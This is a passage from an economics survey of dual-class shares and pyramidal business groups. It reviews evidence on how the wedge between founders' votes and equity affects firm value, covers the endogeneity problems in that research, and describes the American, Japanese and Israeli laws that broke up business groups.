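Google's ten-vote shares convert to one-vote shares before anyone sells them on the market. The founders' sales therefore reduced their votes as well as their equity, and alone would have narrowed the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity. The gap widened mainly because other early investors sold their ten-vote shares, which left the founders with a larger share of the remaining votes.

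Between 2014 and 2018, the difference between the founders' control rights and cash-flow rights shrank slightly, while the ratio of control rights to cash-flow rights rose. The ratio is the better guide to the founders' incentives here because the multiplier in the project formula, (1 − *a*)/*a*, also rose, from 2.8 in 2005 to 6.2 in 2014 and 7.8 in 2018.

A wedge can also widen without insiders selling shares. The Finish Line, an American shoe retailer, went public in 1992 and later sold new one-vote shares three times to pay for about 400 stores. Its three founders ended up with 12.8 percent of the equity and 57.9 percent of the votes (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, *What's in a vote?*, 2008).

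Google and the Finish Line are unusually clear cases. Across all the dual-class companies with ownership data in Cremers and colleagues' study, directors' and executives' average equity stake fell from 43.8 percent at the end of the first year to 35.0 percent three years later. The average wedge rose from 14.7 points to 22.7 by the eighth year, partly because of changes in which companies remained in the sample. Among the 251 companies with complete data for five years, the wedge grew only from 17.8 to 20.4 points.

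### From a premium to a discount

Cremers and colleagues published *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* in a journal in 2024. Their working paper covers 8,277 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had dual-class shares. They tried to match each of these with a single-class company in the same industry that had gone public within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest return on assets.

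This gave them 563 pairs. The table compares average market-to-book ratios in the pairs and among all companies.

| Year-end after going public | Dual-class, matched | One-vote, matched | Gap, matched | Gap, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.20 | 2.81 | +0.39 | −0.10 |
| 3rd | 2.40 | 2.22 | +0.18 | −0.09 |
| 5th | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 7th | 1.76 | 2.06 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| 9th and later | 1.72 | 1.89 | −0.17 | −0.39 |

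In the matched pairs, dual-class companies started out worth 14 percent more than their single-class counterparts, lost that premium within five years, and were worth less by the seventh. Cremers and colleagues found the same pattern among all companies after adjusting for industry, size, profits, research spending and other differences, with a premium of 0.18 in the first year and an eventual discount of 0.17.

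The timing of the discount is uncertain. In two of their three robustness tests, it appeared only from the ninth year. Kim and colleagues, who followed companies for longer, found a premium for most of the first decade and a statistically significant discount only around the fiftieth year. The later averages also cover fewer companies. Of the 559 matched dual-class companies with data in the first year, 224 remained in the eighth. The rest had merged, left the stock market, unified their shares or not yet reached that age.

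The early premium fits the idea that some founders need protection. Dual-class companies had a clear premium if a founder under 50 still held a top job at the time of the IPO, but not if the founder was older. With young founders, the premium was 0.57 over the first six years and had disappeared by years seven and eight.

The later decline in value fits the argument that a wider wedge lowers a company's value. By the seventh and eighth years, dual-class companies whose wedge had grown since the first year had seen their market-to-book ratio fall by about 0.5 relative to one-vote companies. For those whose wedge had not grown, the fall was about 0.2 and not statistically significant. However, insiders who expect trouble may sell their one-vote shares early, so the wedge could grow before a fall in value without causing it.

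These averages also combine dual-class companies that started at a premium to their match with those that started at a discount. An earlier version of the paper, *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018), separates the two groups. The first group gradually lost its premium, but the second kept its discount. If the premium had faded only because unusually high prices tend to come down, the unusually low prices should have recovered too.

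### Why studies disagree about young companies

Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies had lower share prices relative to fundamentals such as earnings than other companies did, both when they went public and for at least five years afterwards. The gap remained after adjusting for industry, growth, profitability and debt. The dual-class companies' later stock returns were not unusually low, so investors do not seem to have overpaid for the shares.

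The choice of comparison companies explains some of the disagreement. The median dual-class company in Cremers and colleagues' data was 11 years old when it went public and had assets of $242 million, while the median one-vote company was 7 years old and had $51 million. Small companies that spend heavily on research often have high market-to-book ratios, because accounts leave out most of the value of their ideas. A dual-class retailer has a low ratio by comparison, whoever controls it. Matching removes this problem, but Cremers and colleagues found no match for 132 dual-class companies, mostly because they were too large, so the matched results may not apply to a company like SpaceX.

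How dual-class companies compare with others also depends on the measure of valuation. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of assets and no debt. The dual-class one is worth $300 million and earns $20 million a year, and the other is worth $280 million and earns $14 million. The dual-class company has the higher market-to-book ratio, 3.0 against 2.8, but the lower price-to-earnings ratio, 15 against 20. Smart and Zutter (2003) found that dual-class companies were at least as profitable as others but cheaper relative to their earnings. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Smart and colleagues also used a version of the market-to-book ratio.

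The kind of company that chooses unequal voting rights has changed as well. Smart and colleagues' draft dates from 2006 and follows companies for five years, so it misses nearly all of the founder-led technology companies that copied Google's 2004 offering. If the premium comes from young founders, it should be easier to find in later data.

Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, used data on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and agreed with Cremers and colleagues. Among companies that had been public for less than 12 years, those with dual-class shares were worth 9 percent more than those without. As companies matured, those with dual-class shares lost 10 percent more of their value than the others, and their profit margins and output per worker also declined more. The voting premium was 3.8 percentage points higher at mature dual-class companies than at young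 ones, which suggests larger private benefits.

Even so, Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on value inconclusive, as they did in their 2008 survey. The evidence that dual-class companies lose value faster than others is stronger than the evidence on whether they start out more valuable.

### A bargain between founders and investors

In Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, the founder's shrinking stake does much of the damage. Kim and colleagues, whose paper replaces Kim and Michaely's, built a model in which the cost can grow even if the stake stays the same. The founder makes an effort at the start that permanently raises the company's cash flow, and then diverts a share of that cash flow each year:

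*b* = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*)).

Here *t* is the number of years since the start, *φ* is the largest share the founder can ever divert, and *τ* is how fast the founder becomes entrenched.

Under one share, one vote, founders put in less effort at the start because shareholders can dismiss them afterward. Dual-class shares encourage more early effort by protecting founders' future private benefits.

Suppose this protection leads to effort that raises the cash flow by 20 percent, *φ* is 25 percent, and *τ* is 0.1. Suppose also that investors want a return 10 percentage points above the cash flow's growth rate. The table compares the dual-class company with a one-vote company.

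| Years since the start | Share the founder diverts | Dividends | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% higher | 5% higher |
| 5 | 10% | 8% higher | 1% lower |
| 12 | 17% | 1% lower | 5% lower |
| 30 | 24% | 9% lower | 9% lower |

The share price falls behind that of a single-class company after about four years because investors already allow for later diversion, although dividends stay higher until the eleventh year. The founder's private benefits cause both the premium and the later discount, so a rule that removed those benefits would also remove some of the founder's effort.

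To test the model, Kim and colleagues studied 186 companies that went public with one vote per share and later adopted dual-class shares. Their market-to-book ratio rose by 0.21 in the year of the change, relative to companies that kept one vote per share. It stayed higher for about five years, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten. Citations to the companies' patents, which Kim and colleagues used as a sign of the founder's effort, rose and stayed higher. These companies chose to switch, so something else about them may have changed at the same time.

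The voting premium rose with age. Within the same company, it was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of the age range than in the youngest, while the average premium was 5.1 percent. The 9.6-point estimate comes from only 114 companies whose share classes both traded.

The result on patents contradicts the earlier paper, in which Kim and Michaely reported that innovation slowed more at dual-class companies as they aged. Better data may be one reason. A widely used patent database leaves out many dual-class companies because it drops patents that match more than one class of stock, and the newer paper fills in the missing data.

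### Where the value goes

In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2008) studied what controllers do with a company's money, which a low share price doesn't show. They examined four kinds of decision at 503 American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. They measured the wedge as a ratio and got very similar results when they used the difference instead. Directors and executives held on average 66.8 percent of the votes and 39.4 percent of the equity.

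Masulis and colleagues began with cash, which is the easiest asset to misuse. If investors trust the people in charge of a company, an extra dollar of cash should add about a dollar to the value of its shares. The researchers compared each company's annual stock return, minus its industry's return, with the change in its cash, adjusting for changes in earnings, debt, dividends and other items that also move share prices. An extra dollar of cash added 8 cents less to share value for each standard-deviation increase in the wedge. If a company's cash grew by $500 million, the difference would be $40 million.

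Chief executives also received more pay at companies with a wider wedge, after adjusting for other differences. Low-vote shares did worse when these companies announced acquisitions, and the companies were less likely to withdraw from a deal that investors disliked. Large increases in capital spending also added less to the value of their shares.

The theory predicts that companies will overpay for acquisitions if private benefits dominate. Investors may undervalue a founder's slow project because they can't judge it, which could also explain the findings on cash and capital spending. Pay is harder to explain this way, because a founder doesn't need a higher salary to pursue a long-term plan. All 503 companies had dual-class shares, so a general difference between dual-class and one-vote companies can't explain these results. But companies with a wide wedge may differ from those with a narrow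 one in other ways, such as age.

### Perpetual control and sunset clauses

Even if unequal votes become harmful, the controller has little reason to agree to unify the company's shares. Suppose unification would cost the founder $20 million in private benefits. A founder with 40 percent of the equity gains from it if the company's value rises by more than $50 million, but one with 12 percent needs a rise of $167 million. Founders with small equity stakes, who have the worst incentives, are therefore the least likely to give up control. Cremers and colleagues found that only 124 of their 695 dual-class companies had unified within nine years, and that unifications became less common after the sixth year.

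*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) is about controllers with very little equity. Cremers and colleagues report Bebchuk and Kastiel's finding that the controller owned less than half the equity in 96.7 percent of dual-class companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American share index, and less than 15 percent in 21.3 percent of them. Bebchuk and Kastiel want companies to disclose these stakes more clearly, and they discuss legal limits on the wedge.

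Their main remedy for perpetual control is a sunset clause, a charter term that ends unequal voting after a set time or event. In their version, shareholders other than the controller vote after a fixed number of years on whether to keep the dual-class structure. Cremers and colleagues cautiously support this if the vote comes at least seven years after the company goes public.

Kim and Michaely found that 66.2 percent of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses applied only if insiders transferred their high-vote shares or let their combined stake fall below a threshold. A founder who wants to stay in control can avoid both. Only 6.4 percent of companies had a clause with a time limit, such as the seven years that Yelp, the review website, set when it went public in 2012.

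Compulsory sunset clauses could do harm too. Cremers and colleagues warned in 2018 that some founders might keep their companies private, and others might take more for themselves shortly before their control expired. Shareholders might also vote to end a structure that was still useful.

In 2019, Kim and Michaely recommended time limits on unequal voting rights, known as sunset clauses, but Kim and colleagues argued in 2026 that such limits weaken the founder's incentive to put effort into the company. They found that when dual-class companies unified their shares, market-to-book ratios fell at those without a sunset clause and did not noticeably change at those with one. They suggest that founders with a sunset clause had made less effort beforehand, so their companies had less to lose. A simpler explanation is that investors knew about the clause, so the share price already reflected the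 end of unequal votes.

Adams and Ferreira question whether unequal votes make a founder so hard to replace. They found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies, and they point to recent theory in which a small equity stake makes control easier to sell. Suppose a founder knows that a company's shares are worth $100, but a buyer thinks they may be worth only $60. The two may never agree on a price if control comes with 40 percent of the equity, but their disagreement involves much less money if it comes with 5 percent. The argument is weakest when private benefits are large, because the founder may not want to give them up at any reasonable price.

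Evidence from companies that now have time limits can't settle the dispute, because their founders chose the limits. A founder who plans to leave within seven years gives up little by accepting a seven-year limit, while one who expects large private benefits from control will refuse it. If companies with time limits do well, the reason may be the kind of founder who accepts a limit, so a law imposing the same limit on every company might not produce the same results.

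## Separating cause from selection

Founders who accept a time limit on their extra votes probably differ from founders who refuse one. Companies with a wedge may likewise differ from companies without one, because someone chose to create it. If that choice depends on a company's prospects, a company with a wedge can have a low share price even if the wedge did no damage. Economists call this problem endogeneity.

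### Why companies with a wedge differ from the start

Demsetz and Lehn made the basic objection in 1985. *Controlling Shareholders and Firm Value* (Larraín and Tapia 2012) summarizes their argument that ownership should have no systematic relation to firm value, because owners can change it whenever a change would make the company worth more. A mining company might do best under an owner with 20 percent of the stock, and a newspaper under one with 70 percent. Any difference in value between the two would then reflect their industries rather than their ownership.

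*One Share, One Vote*, a survey by Adams and Ferreira (2007), describes a study by Lehn and colleagues (1990) of American companies whose owners wanted tighter control. The owners could take the company private by buying out the other shareholders, or keep it listed and adopt dual-class shares. The companies that adopted dual-class shares had been growing faster and spent more on research than those that went private, so they probably expected to need the stock market again. Someone who compared the two groups later could easily mistake this earlier growth for an effect of unequal voting rights.

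Demsetz and Lehn's argument assumes that a company's ownership can change without loss or resistance. But a controller who sells shares has less reason to run the company well, and one who gets large private benefits from control may block a change that would help everyone else.

Sometimes a trait that researchers can't observe causes both the wedge and a firm's low value. A family that sees its newspaper as a legacy may insist on keeping the votes and also refuse to close a bureau that loses money. If the family would refuse even if it owned most of the equity, its attachment to the paper, rather than the wedge, explains the low value.

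Adams and Ferreira suggest that weak legal protection for investors could also explain the East Asian discount, since it might both encourage wide wedges and lower share prices. However, the discount also appeared within Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand separately, where the companies being compared were subject to the same law.

Poor growth prospects can lead to both a wedge and a low share price. Suppose one founder has many good projects and will need to sell shares for years to fund them, while another owns a chain of laundries with no room to expand. Keeping extra votes would make it more expensive for the first founder to raise money by selling shares. The second founder does not need to sell more shares, and extra votes would let him demand a larger part of the price in any later takeover. Ten years later, the laundry chain has a wedge and a low market-to-book ratio, both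 because its prospects were poor from the start.

Claessens and colleagues dismissed this possibility in East Asia because owners rarely change their stakes in response to share prices. Adams and Ferreira reply that market-to-book ratios change slowly too. A founder's expectations when the company goes public could therefore explain both its ownership and its value many years later.

### Which results are fragile

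In the 2007 survey, most of the studies comparing values across companies found a discount where votes exceeded equity. But few of the results remained statistically significant once researchers entered votes and cash-flow rights as separate variables. Some of the apparent harm from extra votes may therefore have come from small equity stakes.

The choice of measure also affects the results. In an early version of their study of large American companies, Villalonga and Amit found that dual-class shares reduced value when they measured the wedge as a difference, but had no effect when they measured it as a ratio. They found that pyramids had no effect when they used the difference and raised value when they used the ratio.

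Cronqvist and Nilsson (2003) compared each Swedish company with itself in different years between 1991 and 1997, which removes the effect of permanent traits such as a family's attachment to its newspaper. Value was lower when the controlling owner had more votes, but the wedge had no significant effect. When they added the owner's equity to the regression, neither votes nor equity had a significant effect. The German study by Edwards and Weichenrieder, which also followed changes within companies, found the expected effects of both votes and equity, but not when it used the weakest-link rule.

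Comparing a company with itself can't deal with anything that changes at the same time as the ownership, such as a founder's retirement.

### A company's name as an instrument

The ideal experiment would hand out extra votes by lottery. Economists instead look for an instrument, something that affects who has the votes but has no other connection with the company's value.

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) looked for instruments among the characteristics that American companies had when they first listed. Their data cover dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, in which insiders held on average about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the equity. In ordinary regressions, company value was higher where insiders had more equity and lower where they had more votes.

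The best predictor of whether a company had dual-class shares was a person's name in the company's name, followed by being in a media industry. Adams and Ferreira report in their 2026 review that when Gompers and colleagues used instruments, the effect of votes almost entirely lost its significance, but the effect of equity generally remained significant.

Whether a company is named after a person is a doubtful instrument, because such a name usually means a founder or founding family is involved, which can affect value directly. Gompers and colleagues had already dropped the media industry as an instrument after noticing that it was correlated with value.

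Suppose that insiders have 5 percentage points more of the votes at companies named after a person, and that these companies have a market-to-book ratio 0.05 lower. If the name affects the ratio only through votes, each extra point of votes lowers the ratio by 0.01. But if the family's presence lowers the ratio by 0.03 regardless of its votes, each point actually lowers it by only 0.004, so the estimate overstates the effect by 0.006. The error is much larger when the name is a weak instrument. If insiders had only 1 extra point of votes at these companies, the same 0.03 would overstate the effect of each point by 0.03.

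Gompers and colleagues' most useful test covers companies in which insiders had most of the votes but less than half the equity, so that control was secure and only the equity varied. In three of the test's five versions, companies where insiders held more equity had higher values. The other two gave no clear result. The instruments seem weak, however, as they fell short of the usual standard for strength.

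The benefit of insiders' equity is the only finding in the study that holds under every method. This supports the incentive effect more than the entrenchment effect. It is still evidence about the wedge, because a founder with secure control widens the wedge by selling equity. Masulis and colleagues never separated the two parts of the wedge, so small equity stakes could explain their findings on cash, pay and acquisitions even if votes did no additional harm.

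### Banks that voted their own shares

American banks once provided a purer case of votes without equity. Some bank trust departments, which invest money for clients, bought shares in their own bank. The clients received the dividends, but the bank's managers could often cast the votes. A congressional study in 1966 found that 210 of the 300 largest banks held such shares. These banks held an average of 8 percent of their own stock and controlled 4.6 percent of their own votes.

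Some states prohibited banks from voting their own shares that they held in trust for clients, and others allowed it, so the number of votes a bank's managers controlled depended partly on where the bank was. Adams and Santos (2006) used the state laws as an instrument and found no sign that a bank's performance had determined how many votes its managers controlled. Banks whose managers controlled more votes performed better up to a point, after which more votes went with worse performance.

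Adams and Ferreira consider this a cleaner measure of control than most, though Adams co-wrote both works. But a manager with 5 percent of the votes can still lose an election, and bank regulators were monitoring the banks. The result suggests that a few votes without equity can be beneficial, perhaps because they protect managers from distraction. It doesn't extend to controllers who hold a majority.

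### Do families make companies weak, or choose weak ones?

Companies low in a Korean chaebol's pyramid earn less than those the family owns directly. The family might be extracting value from them, or it might have put weak companies there in the first place, as Almeida and Wolfenzon's model predicts. It may be possible to distinguish these explanations without an instrument.

Almeida and colleagues could separate cause from selection because Korean records show when a company joined a group. A company's profit in the year before it joined can't result from anything the family did to it later. They identified 303 companies that joined between 1998 and 2004, but had accounts for only 214 of them.

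Families tended to put companies that were less profitable in that earlier year into pyramids and to own the more profitable ones directly. Companies already in a group also tended to move lower in the pyramid after they had done badly. Profits did not decline in the year after a company entered a pyramid, although they should have if the family had begun to divert money from it. Dividends and accruals didn't change either. Accruals are the gap between reported profit and cash received, and can be a sign of manipulated accounts.

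This is the best evidence that selection explains at least part of the poor performance of pyramid companies. But one year is a short time in which to detect tunneling. The period also came after the Asian crisis, when Korea had already reformed its company boards, and families might have behaved differently before then.

The study also doesn't rule out that families harmed minority shareholders. Almeida and colleagues found that chaebols paid an average of 1.54 times the book value of equity for 144 new companies, and that purchases at higher multiples tended to go into pyramids. They interpret a high price as a sign of a poor deal, but it could also reflect good prospects, or tunneling if the seller was a friend of the family.

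The companies that make these purchases, which Almeida and colleagues call central firms, trade at a discount to other listed companies in the group, and the discount is larger for those that buy more. Investors apparently expect a central firm to make acquisitions that reduce its value. In that case its minority shareholders bear the loss, although the companies below it in the pyramid usually have a wider wedge. Researchers who use a regression to look for the damage at the bottom of the pyramid would therefore be examining the wrong companies.

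### Companies that change their own votes

Researchers can compare a company's value before and after it merges two share classes into one. Smart and colleagues found that 37 American companies that unified within five years of going public had abnormal stock returns of 5 to 6 percent around the change. Pajuste (2005) studied 493 companies in seven European countries, some with one share class and some with two, and found that market-to-book ratios rose after unification but operating performance did not improve. Investors may have expected to receive more of the same profits, which would make sense if the controller had been diverting some of them.

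Companies that choose to unify their share classes are a biased sample. Suppose unification would raise the value of three companies' shares by 2, 10 and 30 percent. Each controller owns a quarter of the equity and would lose private benefits worth 4 percent of the shares' value. A controller agrees only if the gain is more than 16 percent, so only the third company unifies. A researcher would measure a gain of 30 percent, although the average for all three is 14 percent.

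Selection can also make the estimated gains from unification too small. Pajuste found that companies were less likely to unify their share classes when the controller had a wide wedge. If those controllers take the most from other shareholders, the companies with the most to gain from unification are underrepresented in the sample.

European companies often unified their share classes when they needed capital, especially for acquisitions. Investors therefore also learned from the announcement that the company planned to grow, which makes the effect of unification itself harder to isolate. In 84 Israeli unifications, Hauser and Lauterbach (2004) found that holders of the high-vote shares received compensation in proportion to the votes they lost, so any gain to the other shareholders is what remained after that payment.

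Companies that adopted unequal votes did not consistently lose value, as they should have if unequal votes simply destroyed it. Adams and Ferreira describe two American studies of largely the same companies. Share prices fell by an average of 0.82 percent in one study and rose by an average of 0.88 percent in the other. The results may differ because the studies used different dates, with one mostly using the day the company mailed its proposal to shareholders. Dimitrov and Jain (2006) studied 178 adoptions and found almost no immediate reaction, but unusual gains of 23 percent over the next four years.

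Owners who adopt dual-class shares have often had control for years, so the new votes may change little. In the 142 adoptions that Bauguess and colleagues (2012) studied, the main shareholders already owned 47 percent of the stock on average. Over the next three years, their equity stake fell by 5 percentage points and their voting power rose by 13. Profitability improved at companies where insiders sold a significant amount of stock, possibly because owners with less of their wealth invested in the company were willing to take more risks. About half of the companies were later taken over, the same proportion as in a comparison group with one vote per share.

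Share prices can rise both when companies adopt unequal voting rights and when they remove them. This makes sense if owners make either change mainly when they expect it to help, but then neither result measures what would happen to a company whose owner was forced to make the change.

A controller's death is an unplanned change in control. Slovin and Sushka (1993) found that share prices rose when a manager with more than 10 percent of the stock died. Johnson and others (1985) studied only sudden deaths and found that prices rose when the executive was a founder, but found no average reaction across all senior executives. These results suggest that some founders stay too long. But a death also brings in a successor and often divides the equity among heirs, so it can't isolate the effect of votes.

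### A regression on companies that the wedge does not harm

Larraín and Tapia simulated an economy of 25,000 companies in which they knew exactly what determined value. In the simulation, each founder meets an investor, and they bargain over who will run the company, how much money each will put in, and how to divide the dividends.

A controller could steal, but other investors limit their investment so that the controller never gains by stealing. Firm value therefore depends only on the controller's talent. Tobin's q is 1.30 under a less talented controller and about 1.59 under a more talented one.

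Larraín and Tapia define the wedge as the amount by which a controlling investor's share of the capital exceeds their share of the dividends. This differs slightly from the usual wedge, which compares votes with cash-flow rights. The gap arises because an investor who takes control usually has to give the founder a generous share of the dividends in return. Sometimes a rich investor with little talent gets control because the company can grow larger with the investor's money. The company then has a wide wedge and a low value, but the wedge did not cause the low value.

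They then ran the usual regressions on the simulated companies.

| What the regression adjusts for | Tobin's q when the wedge is 10 points wider |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.04 lower |
| Controller's share of the capital | 0.03 lower |
| Size and debt | 0.04 lower |
| Controller's share of the capital, size and debt | 0.15 higher |

All four estimates are highly significant, but none of them measures an effect of the wedge. The sign changes because a company's size and debt are settled in the same bargain as its wedge. If two companies match in all these respects but have different wedges, their controllers probably differ in talent, and the estimated effect of the wedge then includes the effect of that difference. Adjusting for more variables can therefore make an estimate worse.

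Larraín and Tapia also ran these regressions on listed Chilean companies from 1990 to 2009 and found no significant effect of the wedge. This is weak evidence that wedges are harmless, because the median company had no wedge. The simulation shows that economists could have found a discount or a premium even if controllers had taken nothing, but it does not show that the discounts found in East Asia and Europe are false.

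### How far each design goes

Recent work has improved the comparisons, but owners still choose the wedge. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that their matched-pair results are descriptive. Adams and Ferreira also point to a new reason for caution about the voting premium. In a model by Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), which has no takeovers, the premium can be zero even when a large investor and the small shareholders want very different things.

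A stronger test needs a change in voting rights that the owner did not choose, such as one forced by a new law. The table compares designs that lack such a change.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing many companies at one date | Measured differences, such as industry and size | Owners' choices, hidden traits, and low value leading to a wedge | Usually lower value with a wedge |
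| Matched pairs followed over time | Differences in industry, age on the market and size at the start | Why founders chose unequal votes | An early premium, then a discount |
| Comparing a company with itself | Permanent traits | Traits that change with ownership | Mixed in Sweden, lower value with more votes in Germany |
| Company name as an instrument | Low value leading to a wedge, if the name matters only through ownership | Direct effects of a founding family | Higher value with more equity, no clear effect of votes |
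| State laws on banks' own shares | Managers gaining votes because their bank did well | Larger blocks of votes and other industries | Better performance up to a point |
| Korean companies before and after joining a group | The group causing earlier low profits | Slow tunneling and overpriced purchases | No fall in profits after a year |
| Voluntary unification | Permanent traits | Owners' reasons and other news | Mostly higher value |
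| Voluntary adoption of unequal votes | Permanent traits | Owners' reasons and other news | Little immediate change, later gains in some studies |
| Sudden death of a founder | The founder's choice of when to leave | The successor and the division of the equity | Higher share price |
| Simulated companies | Reading the sign of an estimate as proof of cause | What real controllers do | Lower or higher value, depending on the adjustments |

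## Laws and index rules that limit the wedge

The cleanest test of the wedge's effects would be a law that forced owners to give it up regardless of their company's prospects. A few governments have passed laws that come close to this. In 1932, American business groups, defined as three or more listed companies under common control, held more than half of the country's non-financial corporate assets. By 1950 they held less than a tenth, after the utilities among them had fought the change in court for years.

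In *The Great Pyramids of America*, Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) traced these groups through old investors' manuals. The table gives their later counts, which Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020) reprint in their four-country comparison, *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*.

| Year | Companies in American groups | Listed companies among them | Share of non-financial corporate assets |
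|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1,506 | 268 | 55.2% |
| 1937 | 1,245 | 189 | 46.2% |
| 1940 | 1,012 | 170 | 45.4% |
| 1950 | 321 | 94 | 9.3% |

### Why American pyramids disappeared

President Franklin Roosevelt cared more about the groups' power over the economy and politics than about their minority shareholders. He thought ordinary antitrust law could not deal with the groups, so his administration introduced measures aimed specifically at them.

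The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 limited each electricity or gas group to one industry, one connected area and two layers of companies. Executives called these limits the "death sentence". The SEC, the American securities regulator, began enforcing them in 1940, and the Supreme Court rejected the last challenge in 1946.

Congress also began to tax dividends that one company paid to another, at a rate that rose from about 2 percent in 1935 to about 14 percent by the early 1940s. The tax applied each time a dividend moved up a layer. At 14 percent, a dollar taxed twice shrinks to 74 cents, and a dollar taxed five times shrinks to 47 cents, before the family pays its own income tax. After further changes in 1942, a parent paid no tax on dividends from a company in which it held at least 85 percent.

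A third law, the Investment Company Act of 1940, covered companies whose assets were mainly shares in other companies. It restricted their borrowing and kept them out of the management of those other companies, unless they owned more than half of each one. Railroad and utility holding companies were exempt.

The evidence is most direct for the utility act. Kandel and colleagues counted 900 companies that left groups between 1937 and 1950, 149 of which were on the SEC's list of companies that had to restructure. Of the 104 departing companies that were listed on a stock exchange, 34 were on the SEC's list. The surviving utility groups went from an average of four layers to two. But only about a fifth of all groups were mainly in utilities, so the act can't explain why groups in manufacturing shrank too.

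For those groups the dividend tax is a more plausible explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. Dividends between companies peaked as a share of all dividends in 1935 and became negligible during the 1940s. The average stake that groups held in their listed companies rose from 66 percent in 1940 to 75 percent in 1950. In a chain with two such stakes, that increase raises the top company's share of the bottom company's cash flow from 44 to 56 percent. Two companies, one in the Du Pont group and one in the Mellon group, said they restructured because of the tax.

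Kandel and colleagues suggest that the Investment Company Act may also have pushed stakes up, because by 1950 they exceeded 50 percent in every group. This evidence is weak because the average stake was already above 50 percent in 1940 in every group except the Pennsylvania Railroad's, and the act didn't apply to railroads.

Family groups disappeared faster than groups whose top company had dispersed shareholders. The tax could explain this, since a family depends on dividends reaching the top and a salaried manager doesn't. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 could explain it equally well, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Those laws forced companies to disclose more and made tunneling harder, which would have cost families the most.

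Antitrust and banking laws do not seem to explain why business groups disappeared. Of 640 antitrust cases in the 1940s, only 15 involved group companies. Banks had to choose between lending and underwriting by 1934, but the Morgan group lasted into the 1940s. Several railroad groups vanished in the 1930s without any new rule affecting them, probably because they had lost business to trucks and in the Depression.

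Kandel and colleagues conclude that several measures worked together, and that governments kept them in place long enough for owners to stop hoping for a reversal. This is reasonable, but the measures were introduced within a few years of each other, and we can't tell from one country what any of them would have done alone.

The episode is also a less direct test of the wedge than the Van Sweringen brothers' pyramid would suggest. Controllers in these groups typically held about 70 percent of the common stock at each level, and Kandel and colleagues found few extreme wedges. Their figures leave out preferred stock and other share classes, so the actual wedges were probably wider. Still, many of the groups that disappeared may have had a fairly small gap between votes and equity.

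### What the break-up did to the utilities

The utility act produced a useful experiment because the companies a group had to give up depended on location. A group could keep the companies in one connected area and had to give up the rest, however good or bad they were.

Pérez-González (2015), in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*, followed 291 electric and gas companies from 1937 to 1960. In 1935, 86 percent of the operating electric companies belonged to a holding company, and by 1955 more than 40 percent of the companies had become independent. A company was three times as likely to become independent if three quarters of its group's affiliates were far from the parent as it was if only a quarter were. He used this geographic spread as an instrument for independence.

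Independent companies were more productive and more profitable than those still in groups. They also grew faster and lost a smaller share of their energy. They did not charge more, and where the old parent had fought the act in court, independence led to much lower prices.

Distance seems a better instrument than whether a company bears its founder's name, because the name can affect value in other ways. Distance could still mislead if remote subsidiaries happened to serve regions that were about to grow. A company that leaves a group loses everything that came with membership, including the wedge, the internal loans and the shared engineers, so the gain is the effect of leaving the group, not of the change in votes alone.

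Mahoney (2012), however, found in *The Public Utility Pyramids* that shares in both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when major events in Congress made the act more likely to pass and rose when events made it less likely. If controllers had mainly been taking value from the subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when the act became more likely to pass. Mahoney takes the price changes as support for the view that public shareholders benefited from having a controller.

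Overcharging of customers may explain part of the conflict between the share prices and the production figures. Suppose a group overcharged households by $10 million a year through inflated fees between its companies, and some of that money reached the subsidiaries' shareholders. Ending the practice would make those shareholders poorer even though the country lost nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pérez-González found higher profits as well. Investors in 1935 may also have failed to foresee gains that came ten or twenty years later, or worried about selling assets in a depression. I would put more weight on the production figures when judging the break-up, because they measure what happened rather than what investors expected.

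Van Orden (2022), in *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, used the act's repeal in 2005 as another experiment. After the repeal made campaign contributions by electric utilities legal in 30 states, regulators in those states allowed utilities higher returns on equity than regulators elsewhere did. This finding is relevant to Roosevelt's worry about political power, which a group can have without a wedge.

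### Japan and Israel

Japan's pyramids ended more abruptly. After the Second World War, the American occupation dissolved the holding companies of the zaibatsu, the family groups that dominated Japanese industry, and banned new holding companies. A commission and a few other agencies took over shares equal to more than 40 percent of the country's corporate assets and sold most of the shares to employees and people who lived near the factories, often at low prices. By 1950, individuals owned about 70 percent of all shares.

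Dispersed ownership did not last, although the families never came back. The occupation had left the big banks almost untouched. During the 1950s banks and companies bought stakes in one another, partly to protect themselves from takeovers, and by the mid-1950s individuals' share of ownership had fallen back to its prewar level. The reform thus eliminated the families' wedge but did not make managers easier to remove.

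Israel reformed without a war or a depression. Its groups had grown in the 1990s, often by borrowing to buy companies that the state was privatizing, and at their peak in 2007 and 2008 about thirty of them controlled roughly three quarters of the Tel Aviv stock market's value (leaving out companies also listed abroad). A government committee first proposed stronger rights for minority shareholders, then changed its mind and recommended restricting the structure itself. The resulting law of 2013 allowed:

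- no more than three layers of companies by 2017, and no more than two by the end of 2019, counting only companies with listed shares or listed bonds
- no group with both large financial and large non-financial businesses after 2019

The law also required officials to consider a group's power across the whole economy when they sold state assets or granted licences, and it limited how much banks could lend to one group.

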